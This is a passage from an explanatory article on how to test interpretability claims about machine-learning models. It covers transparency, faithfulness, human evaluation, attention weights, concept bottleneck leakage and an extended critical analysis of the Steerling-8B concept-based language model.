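# What counts as evidence that an AI system is interpretable: proofs of concept and empirical validation

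## What an interpretability claim asserts

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how a trained machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and adds that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive.

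People ask for interpretability when a good score on test data is not enough to answer their questions about a model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data had in fact died less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients less care, and the model's accuracy on past cases would not have revealed the danger.

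Lipton also found that papers used the word "interpretable" for several different properties, often without saying which. Calling a model interpretable can mean at least five things: that people can inspect its mechanism, that an explanation matches what the model computes, that people understand the explanation, that the explanation holds for other inputs and other models, or that it helps someone do a task. A different observation would refute each claim, and a paper can have excellent evidence for one and none for the others.

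### Networks, transformers and their parts

A neural network is a function made of a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. A typical step multiplies some numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights are the network's parameters. Training sets them automatically, by small corrections over many examples, and they stay fixed once training ends. Because this process is automatic, the developers who design it usually do not know the procedure it produces. Steps at the same stage form a layer, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. ResNet, a popular image classifier in 2018, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, *Explaining Explanations*, 2018).

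A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows as a series of additions. At each position in the text, layer number *l* adds two things to the vector it receives:

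$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_{l-1} + \text{Attn}_l \qquad\qquad x_l = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}_l$$

The running total *x* is the residual stream. The first addition comes from the layer's attention heads, which carry information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one and adds the weighted sum of their transformed vectors. The second addition comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Because the parts combine by addition, researchers can split a score into direct contributions from each head and block if they treat some rescaling steps as constant. This split is convenient, but it leaves out the effects a part has through later parts.

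Heads, blocks and neurons are parts of the architecture, and they need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore distinguishes a component, where computation happens, from a feature, a variable represented in the activations. In practice, a feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Single neurons are poor candidates because one neuron may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active. Researchers try to separate these features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025)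 acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) represents the model as a graph, with heads and blocks as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, so a circuit is a sparse subgraph. Researchers test circuits by intervening on the model, using methods such as ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital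 of France is". If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, those activations carry the information that differs between the prompts. The patch does not test for information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### Inspecting the mechanism

Mechanical transparency is the property that people can inspect and follow the steps by which a part of a model produces its output. A linear model is the usual example. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products:

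$$y = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Two linear models can be equally open to inspection even when a person can follow only the smaller one by hand. If a model has five inputs, a person can work out a prediction in about a minute. A model with 10,000 inputs works the same way. Every weight is still visible, and each still gives the amount by which the output changes when that input rises by one and the others stay fixed. But at five seconds per multiplication, the multiplications alone would take almost fourteen hours for a single prediction.

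Lipton has terms for this difference. He calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, even if nobody could hold all of them in mind together. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. Linear models have it because their training can be proved to converge to a unique solution, a guarantee that deep networks lack. The model with 10,000 inputs is therefore algorithmically transparent but not simulatable. It is decomposable if its inputs mean something to the reader, but not if they are anonymous codes or the product of heavy preprocessing.

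Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, because a large enough one may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. For a decision tree, "small enough to follow" can refer to the whole model or to a single prediction. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints, far too many to survey, but any single prediction takes only ten answers.

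Readable weights are easy to misinterpret. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. In both cases the weight correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but it doesn't justify a claim about vaccines themselves.

The terms have also changed meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding the procedure a finished model follows to produce its output, while *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical path from input to output is fully open. A deep network with published weights plainly fails Lipton's definition but comes close to meeting the 2026 one, if that is read literally.

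A system can be open to inspection without anyone understanding it. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability in terms of explanations that draw on domain knowledge, ideally in the form of logical rules, and sets no limit on their length. By this definition, the Linux source code is interpretable, although it might overwhelm a developer. Zhang and colleagues say the same of deep decision trees and of high-dimensional linear models with interpretable inputs. Their position is consistent, but it leaves open whether anyone has understood the system. Gilpin and colleagues similarly point out that a complete explanation of any network is always available, since one can list all its operations and parameters.

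A claim of mechanical transparency is empty if it means only that the model's numbers can be inspected. Whoever makes the claim has to name a part of the model and give the steps by which that part works. A reader can then refute the claim by finding a step that nobody can explain, or by carrying out the steps on an input and getting a different output than the part does. Some architectures are designed to make such steps available, for instance by including a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which every prediction has to pass.

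### Matching the computation

The weights of a linear model are the model, so a list of them describes exactly what it computes. Explanations of neural networks can be false. Most are much shorter than the network, and many are post hoc, meaning they were made after training for a model that wasn't designed to provide them.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier papers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They describe a system in which a second component, trained on human-written explanations, produces a text to accompany each prediction. These texts are likely to sound right because they imitate human ones, but nothing guarantees that they reflect the model's computation.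 A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case when a judge reads it alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that it gives the model's reasons.

The natural way to refute a claim of faithfulness is to derive a consequence from the explanation and show that the model's behaviour contradicts it. For example, a heat map that colours the words of a text by their supposed importance might mark one word as decisive. If deleting that word leaves the prediction unchanged, the heat map looks wrong, but it may still be right. In a film review containing both "superb" and "excellent", either word might be enough for a positive verdict, so removing one changes nothing even though both played a part. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this weakness to the test's assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which they decline to endorse.

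They find two more common assumptions. One is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so an explanation method is unfaithful if its explanations change sharply while inputs and outputs barely change. The other is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a faithful method must give both models the same explanation. This second assumption is doubtful, because two sorting programs can return identical lists by different steps, and accurate explanations of them should differ. A failed test based on such an assumption therefore counts against an explanation only to the extent that the assumption is plausible in that case.

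The same paper argues that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. They would need to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Their judgments measure plausibility instead. The paper also advises checking the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim. Attention weights were considered inherently interpretable until several papers cast doubt on their faithfulness.

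Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that hunting for single counterexamples had become unproductive. An explanation shorter than the model loses information, so it will always fail to match the model on some inputs. They call for assessing how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, and over a particular region of inputs. One counterexample disproves the claim that an explanation is always faithful, but testing the claim that it is faithful on most film reviews requires measuring how often it fails.

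Claims about single components need the same care. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that a question such as "What does this head do?" does not specify its target, and asks researchers to state the causal quantity they mean and the interventions that bear on it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives a reason to require this. Even if a head matters for a behaviour, its activations contain recoverable information about some variable, and the effect of ablating it is reversible, this evidence does not show that the head has a particular meaning or role unless an intervention tests that role directly.

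### What people understand

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide the ways of testing whether people understand an explanation into three kinds, based on who takes part and what task they do. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users doing their real task, for example doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, often using lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to find. Functionally-grounded evaluation scores a formal proxy for quality, such as how few terms a model uses, without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate where earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy.

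Human-grounded tests include forward simulation, in which participants get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one. A third test shows participants two explanations and asks which is better, but this measures preference, and people can prefer an explanation that teaches them nothing. The simulation tests are more exacting and can refute a claim of interpretability. If people who have the explanation predict the model's output no better than people who lack it, the explanation has not helped them understand the model, however satisfied they feel.

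With 10,000 inputs, the linear model would pass a functionally-grounded check that tested only for linearity, but it would very probably fail forward simulation by hand. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability in roughly this way, by the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a function as interpretable if its user, reasoning from the same inputs, reaches the same results. Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user as well as the model, so the same model can be interpretable to an actuary but not to her client.

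Understanding and faithfulness can conflict. Gilpin and colleagues cite Bernease Herman's warning that human evaluations favour simpler descriptions, and so may reward persuasive systems over transparent ones. Authors also use the term "functionally-grounded" differently. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses it for how well an explanation reflects the model, which is faithfulness, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim meant any formal proxy that doesn't require people.

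### Other inputs and other models

An explanation may be right about the cases examined and wrong about others. Lipton's example is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. The map describes how the network behaves near one image, and changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Labels for features run the same risk. Researchers often name a direction in a model's activations by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for a theme. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators saw very different meanings in the same directions depending on which dataset the texts came from. Each label would have looked well supported to someone who had used only one dataset.

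A claim that an explanation generalises is a claim about a population of inputs or models, and it becomes refutable once the author specifies that population. A claim about inputs is refuted if the explanation's predictions fail on a fresh sample more often than the author allowed. Researchers can test a claim about models by retraining the same architecture from a different random start, or by examining a larger model, and checking whether the mechanism is still there. Failing these tests would not refute a proof of concept, which shows that something works in at least one chosen case. For example, researchers found that a small transformer had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by a method based on Fourier transforms. That finding would remain true even if larger models used a different method, and by itself it is not evidence about them.

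*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) graded four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. The four were SAEs, concept bottlenecks, attention, and probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to detect a concept in a model's activations. None met all three standards, attention met none of them, and SAEs failed on reproducibility. These grades are a position paper's judgements, not measurements, but they concern properties that a claim about new inputs or new models depends on.

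### Help with a task

The remaining claim is that the explanation helps people in practice, for example by helping a doctor catch more errors or an engineer fix a fault sooner. Application-grounded evaluation tests this directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others with the same task. The claim fails if users do no better with the explanation than without it. A claim that the method is worth the effort also fails if a simpler method helps as much. Sharkey and colleagues reported in January 2025 that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in fair comparisons with simpler methods.

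An explanation can help users with a task even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that classifies texts and presents heat maps as explanations. The map highlights random content words when the system's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the maps that look sensible and distrust the others, so their decisions improve. But the highlighted tokens are unrelated to the model's reasoning. The maps work as a signal of confidence, and an experiment that measured only users' performance would count them as a success.

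## What a design guarantees by construction

One way to avoid false explanations is to make the explanation part of the model's arithmetic. If an architecture computes its output by adding separate terms, the terms add up to the output for every input, and no experiment is needed to confirm this. People still need empirical evidence to determine whether they have named the terms correctly, how the model arrived at them, and what would happen if someone changed one. This is true even of a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that its makers chose the architecture or training so that people can read parts of its computation.

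### An output that splits exactly

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a language model whose output splits exactly into contributions from past inputs. It is a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and keeps a running state, a vector *h*, that it updates at each step. Most recurrent networks pass every update through a nonlinear function, but this one has none. Each character *x* has its own matrix and its own vector, and the update is

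$$h_t = W_{x_t}h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

Substituting the first update into the second gives the state after two characters:

$$h_2 = W_{x_2}W_{x_1}h_0 + W_{x_2}b_{x_1} + b_{x_2}$$

The starting state supplies the first term, the first character the second and the second character the third. Longer texts work the same way. Every character contributes its own vector *b*, carried forward by the matrices of the characters that follow it. The scores for the next character are a linear function of the state, so they split too:

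$$\ell_t = b_{ro} + \sum_{s=0}^{t}\kappa_s^t \qquad\qquad \kappa_s^t = W_{ro}\,(W_{x_t}\cdots W_{x_{s+1}})\,b_{x_s}$$

Here *W*<sub>ro</sub> and *b*<sub>ro</sub> convert the state into scores, and the term for *s* = 0 comes from the starting state. A nonlinear function would prevent this split. Suppose a network replaces negative numbers with zero, and two inputs contribute 3 and −2. Together they give 1, but separately they give 3 and 0, so the inputs no longer have fixed contributions.

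After the letters "annual reve", the model has to predict either "n" (for "revenue") or "r" (for "reverse"). Foerster and colleagues added up the contributions, without any approximation, and found that "reve" alone favours "r", but the contribution from "annual" changes the prediction to "n".

A character's contribution can differ from the effect of deleting it, even when the contributions add up exactly to the result. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero. The first character adds 2, and the second multiplies the state by 3 and adds 1. The result is 7, with 6 from the first character and 1 from the second. Deleting the second character, however, lowers the result by 5, because that character also tripled the 2 from the first.

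With this design, the network performed about as well as an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, on one test and worse on others. With about 1.3 million parameters, it reached 1.58 bits per character (lower is better) on Text8, a set of Wikipedia text, compared with 1.59 for an LSTM. On the larger Billion Word Benchmark, its best result was 1.36, compared with 1.1 for the best LSTM.

Foerster and colleagues went on to fully reverse engineer a much smaller network trained on a toy task. This network had 35 units and read a stream of round and square brackets mixed with a meaningless letter. It had to report how deeply each kind of bracket was nested, from zero to five, one step late. The researchers could follow every step after changing the coordinates used to describe the network's state. In the new coordinates, twelve dimensions store the current depths, with one marker for each kind of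 bracket. Twelve more store the depths due for output, and the remaining eleven have no noticeable effect. The matrix for "[" moves the square-bracket marker up one place, to a maximum of five, and leaves the round-bracket marker unchanged.

That is mechanical transparency in the demanding sense, since a reader could carry out the steps and catch a mistake. The Text8 model has the same algebra, with 216 units and 27 matrices. The researchers found, for instance, that a character's influence on it fades quickly over the next ten or so characters and more slowly after that, but they gave no comparable account of what its matrices do. The architecture made the sum exact in both networks, but the researchers worked out the procedure for only one of them, which took further work even though the problem was easy.

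### Visible weights and interpretable models

Attention weights seem to offer something similar in ordinary networks. They are part of the computation, are positive and sum to one, and anyone can print them beside the words of a text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace asked whether a high weight on a word means that the word mattered to the prediction. They used recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as text classification and question answering. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, including the change in output when a word was left out. Jain and Wallace could also often find a very different set of weights that left a prediction almost unchanged.

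Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with the rest of the model, so swapping in new weights for one input at a time doesn't produce a model that anyone could have trained. They trained complete alternative models instead, and found it harder to keep the predictions while making the attention differ. On some of the datasets, a model with uniform attention weights did about as well as one with learned weights, which makes those datasets poor tests of whether attention weights explain predictions. They also argued that finding a second account that fits the prediction shows that the first isn't the only one, but the first may still be an explanation.

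Neither side disputed that the weights are real. But a word's contribution to the score depends on its vector as well as its weight. If a model puts weight 0.9 on a vector that would add 0.1 to the score at full weight, and weight 0.1 on a vector that would add 10, the contributions are 0.09 and 1, so the word with the smaller weight matters more. In a recurrent network, the vector at each word also contains information from neighbouring words, so a large weight on "film" may reflect the "awful" next to it.

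In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued more generally that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of cases is wrong about one in ten, and a person facing a bail decision can't know whether theirs is one of those cases. Even where the outputs match, the explanation may use different variables from the model. Rudin proposed instead training a model that people can read, under constraints suited to the field.

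Rudin argued that models designed to be interpretable often predict no worse than other models when the data consist of meaningful variables. Her best-known example is a short rule list, based on age and criminal history, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used by American courts. She also argued that when many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. Her case is strong for tables of a few dozen well-chosen variables but weaker for text, where the inputs are tokens and somebody first has to supply the meaningful variables.

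### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck supplies them inside the network. Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model turns the input into scores for named concepts, and another part predicts the answer from those scores alone:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}\; c \;\xrightarrow{\;\psi\;}\; y$$

For an X-ray of a knee, the concepts might include bone spurs, and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the answers. If the second part is linear, the output is

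$$y = b + w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n$$

It follows that inputs with the same concept scores must get the same answer, and that raising one score by *δ* while holding the others fixed changes the output by exactly *wδ*. These guarantees don't depend on the names of the concepts, because *c*₁ is defined only as the number the first part of the network produces.

Mahinpei and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), examined how extra information gets into those numbers, a fault known as concept leakage. A concept score is usually a fraction between 0 and 1, and fractions have room for more than a yes or no. Suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she" as the next word, and its only concepts are "sports" and "cooking". It computes

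$$y = 20\,c_{\text{sports}} + 15\,c_{\text{cooking}} - 17$$

and picks "he" if the result is positive.

| Text | "sports" | "cooking" | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report about a man | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | he |
| Match report about a woman | 0.80 | 0 | −1 | she |
| Recipe column by a man | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | he |
| Recipe column by a woman | 0.05 | 1 | −1 | she |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the "sports" unit identifies sports texts perfectly, so checking its accuracy would reveal no problem. The arithmetic is also correct. In the first row "sports" contributes 18 points, and lowering its score from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers the result by exactly 2, as the formula predicts. But those 2 points encode gender, not sport, and they decide the answer in every row. A reader who sees that "sports" contributed 18 points towards "he" will wrongly conclude that the text's topic decided the answer.

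Leakage arises because the model is trained to predict accurately, and extra information in the concept scores can help it do so. Koh and colleagues tested a version that trains the two parts separately and gives the second part the true concept labels, so training no longer rewards leakage. But the second part then never learns to handle the first part's mistakes.

### Steerling-8B: a sum with a remainder

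Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to a general language model with about eight billion parameters. Their company, Guide Labs, calls it Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly one after another. A transformer, the backbone, produces a hidden state *h* at each position. A concept module then rewrites that state before the last matrix turns it into scores:

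$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the vectors of 33,732 known concepts, which have names. The second is the same for about 100,000 unknown concepts, which the model learned without names. The third is the residual. Since the last step is linear, the score of any output token *y* splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = w_y\cdot\hat k \;+\; w_y\cdot\hat u \;+\; w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

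Here *w*<sub>y</sub> is the row of the last matrix for *y*. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs limited the sum to the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts, so a reader has at most 160 concept terms and a remainder to examine.

The concepts and the residual sum exactly to the hidden state *h* because the residual is defined as whatever is left after subtracting the concepts from *h*. The same would be true if the concept vectors were random, since *h* = *v* + (*h* − *v*) for any vector *v*. With the residual included, the last step receives the same hidden state it would have received without a concept module, so the equation alone gives no reason to think that the concepts matter.

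Madsen and colleagues warn that a dominant residual would leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", and they rely on training to prevent it. They switch the residual off on 10% of training steps at first and 30% later, so that the model has to predict from the concepts alone on those steps. Another part of the training objective pushes the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones leave out. The team also tried removing the residual altogether, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. How much the concepts contribute to a prediction therefore depends on training and has to be measured.

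### Five conditions

The paper defines inherent interpretability by five conditions, always relative to a stated kind of explanation and a stated kind of intervention.

| Condition | What it requires | What supports it in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | Architecture |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts, within a set tolerance, how an intervention changes a score | Algebra, for edits to the final sum |
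| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the altered states that the intervention creates | Training on masked tokens and, later, on injected concepts |
| Interpretation | Each description accurately says what its variable encodes | Measurement |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Measurement |

Guide Labs did the measuring itself, on its own model and with its own concept library. The definition covers only specified questions about an output, and the paper states that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

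Agreement is the best-supported condition. If a concept has activation 0.5 and its vector would add 4 points to a token's score at full strength, the concept contributes 2 points, and setting its activation to zero removes exactly 2. This holds only if the residual stays fixed. If the program recomputed the residual as "whatever is left", the residual would absorb the 2 points and the score would not change.

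That guarantee does not extend to Guide Labs' steering method, which adds a concept's vector to the hidden state at several layers inside the backbone. The change passes through nonlinear blocks before it reaches the sum. Madsen and colleagues expected a model built around concepts to respond to steering. They tested a late checkpoint from the main training run on 72 random concepts, with a language model as judge. For roughly a third of less frequent concepts, the corresponding unit never became active at any strength they tried. Steered text expressed the target concept somewhat more than text from a prompt that named it (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but its quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). The model had not been trained with injected concepts, so the intervention failed the validity condition. The team then added short training phases that rewarded the model for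 responding, after which the concept score rose to 1.25 and quality to 1.06.

The design also only partly secures the validity of explanations in terms of input tokens. Because the model learned from masked text, masking a word puts the model in a familiar situation, which is an advantage over blanking out words in an ordinary language model. But Guide Labs computes its token scores with integrated gradients, a method that moves each token's vector gradually from the mask to the real word and adds up the sensitivities along the way. The paper describes this path as one the model was trained on, although training covers only the two ends, since a vector that is 40% mask and 60% "contract" never occurs in text.

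For coverage, the paper reports a concept contribution of 0.85 after the main training run, 0.88 after the additional training and 0.89 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. This measure adds up the absolute sizes of the known (named), unknown (unnamed) and residual terms and gives the share from the first two. Because it counts known and unknown concepts together, a high value doesn't show that the known ones contribute most of the score. Large terms that cancel also inflate it. If the known concepts add 5 points, the unknown ones subtract 4.9 and the residual adds 0.3, the score is 0.4 and the residual supplies three quarters of it, yet the concept contribution is 0.97.

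### Do the names fit?

The interpretation condition depends on where the names came from. Guide Labs cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, tag each one. It grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the same model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The 33,732 entries are about 33,600 topics plus small sets of labels for tone, demographic references and alignment. A smaller model then learned to assign these labels and annotated the whole training corpus.

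The resulting labels are rough. On chunks the smaller model had not trained on, its labels averaged 2.94 for relevance, on a scale where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present. Mistral-Small, which had written the tags and names, also judged the labels. Human raters scored small matched samples about 0.4 points higher, so there is no sign that Mistral-Small was lenient, but any mistake it made both in writing the tags and names and in judging the labels would be hard to detect.

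Steerling-8B's error in predicting these labels, the concept loss, is 0.002. A low loss is easy to achieve here because almost all of the 33,732 labels are absent from any given chunk. The annotator assigned about eight per chunk on held-out text. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023. Because the model's loss is rounded to 0.002, we can't tell from it how much better the model does than that predictor.

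A language model may also give a fluent name to a cluster that no person would recognise, so Guide Labs ran a two-phase study with people. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words that were unusually frequent in the chunks carrying that label. Nine annotators, who saw only these lists, named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating across 303 responses was 3.52. Annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27%, and an incoherent or noisy list in 17%.

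In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well several candidate names fitted a word list, without knowing where the names came from. No annotator rated a name they had written.

| Candidate name | Mean fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Name from the concept library | 3.98 | 205 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 | 402 |
| Name of a different concept with a similar text embedding | 2.72 | 205 |
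| Name of a neighbouring concept in the taxonomy | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

Including wrong names makes this a good design, because it shows that the raters were not just approving every plausible name. Raters preferred the library's name to a human one in 62% of paired comparisons (95% interval 58% to 66%). The library also came out ahead in a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and between concepts, though that estimate was less precise (odds ratio 2.38, interval 1.23 to 4.01).

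Agreement in the first phase was moderate, with an intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between concepts) of 0.43. All annotators agreed on whether the list was coherent for 53% of the concepts. The second phase covered only 34 concepts, and all eight annotators rated 20 of them, so those 20 account for 160 of the 205 sets of ratings. The sample took ten concepts from each of nine subject areas and ten from all the others combined, but science alone makes up 38% of the library, so the averages may not hold for the library as a whole.

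The study's main limit, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the word lists came from labelled text and no participant saw anything that Steerling-8B had computed. The study supports the claim that people recognise many of the library's categories and accept their names. It does not show that a name describes what the model's own variable encodes, which the interpretation condition requires. In the example with "he" and "she", the chunks labelled "sports" would have produced a list full of matches and leagues, and the raters would rightly have approved the name without noticing that the unit's score contained information about gender.

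Another of the paper's measures tests the model more directly. A language model reads the output tokens that each concept's vector raises most and rates from 1 to 5 how well they match the concept's name. Steerling-8B averaged 3.73 after the main training run and 3.81 after instruction tuning. These scores are evidence of how a concept affects the output, but not of what makes it active, so a leaky "sports" unit could still score well. The training phases for steering directly rewarded concepts for raising their typical words, which makes the later scores less independent than the first.

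Guide Labs took steps against leakage. Early in training, the model predicted from the true concept labels instead of its own estimates, much as in Koh and colleagues' separate training. The team then reduced the share of true labels, to half in the main run and eventually to zero, because true labels are not available when people use the model. By the end, the model again had an incentive to encode extra information in the scores, limited mainly by the requirement that the scores match the labels. The paper's measure of independence compares known concepts with unknown ones, so it would not detect information about gender in the "sports" score.

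### Scale and cost

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the concept module makes a model worse, and whether the effect grows with scale. They trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module, at four compute budgets spanning three orders of magnitude, with four to six model sizes per budget. They then fitted curves to the prediction loss and extended them to Steerling-8B. One curve predicted a loss of 2.61, which is close to the actual 2.72 for such a long extrapolation. A straight-line fit on logarithmic axes predicted about 2.25.

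The paper concludes that interpretability raises the loss by a small, fixed amount. The fits support only the weaker claim that the penalty did not grow in the range tested. For diffusion models, the estimated loss with unlimited compute falls from 2.66 without the module to 1.94 with it. Taken literally, these estimates imply that restricting the model would improve it in the long run. But the 90% interval on the second figure runs from about 0.14 to 2.47, so the data hardly constrain it. Part of the problem is that the concept library is the same size in every model. It makes up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest networks but only about 4% at eight billion parameters. This handicapped the smallest networks and made the improvement with scale look steeper.

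All four of the paper's interpretability measures improved with compute in these experiments, but the large model's results were mixed when compared with predictions. A curve based on compute alone predicted an overlap between known and unknown concepts of 2.16, where lower is better. The actual overlap was 1.55, which the paper counts as better than expected. A second curve, which treats model size and amount of data separately and fitted the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, so by that standard the large model did much worse than expected. The overlap rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

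The Steerling-8B base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six other open models averaged 57.8%, so Steerling-8B was about 11% below them in relative terms, but they had used between 2 and 16 times as much training compute. It beat LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but trailed OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was larger after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. These results show that a language model with a concept module can be a usable small model. They don't show how much the module itself affects performance, because the other models also differ in data, training and compute. The matched pairs in the scaling experiments are better evidence of that effect.

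### What happens before the sum

At eight billion parameters, about 96% of the model lies outside the concept module. A reader can see from the sum that a concept for contract law added 1.5 points to the word "breach", but not why that concept was active. That depends on the backbone, a transformer with attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Making the last step exact leaves the backbone as opaque as any other transformer of its size. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers address that part directly by forcing most of the weights inside the network to zero.

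*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory from outside Guide Labs, with a stricter test of whether concepts control an output. It starts from what a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time needs. One requirement is that fixing the concepts should fix the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture must not change the answer. Otherwise, a person who adjusts the concepts does not control everything that drives the model. The theory is not wholly independent of the work on Steerling-8B, since Madsen and colleagues cite it and thank Barbiero for comments on their paper.

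Koh and colleagues' bottleneck passes this test by construction, but Steerling-8B's design doesn't guarantee that its named concepts will. Two texts can activate all 33,732 named concepts to the same degree and still get different next-word predictions, because the unknown concepts and the residual also feed into the output.

The theory's requirement for the meaning of a concept is just as demanding. Whenever a change to the input makes something larger in the user's eyes, the model's score for "size" must rise. Applying this requirement to the "sports" unit would expose the leak. If the match report about a man were rewritten to contain slightly more sport and to be about a woman, a reader would say that the sports content had gone up, but the unit's score would fall from 0.90 to about 0.80.

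Barbiero and colleagues distinguish between encouraging such requirements with a penalty during training and building them into the architecture, which guarantees them for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. They report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. But they define a concept's meaning by reference to a person's judgements, so whether a unit should be called "sports" still depends on what people say about actual texts.

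## Tests with known answers and tests on random models

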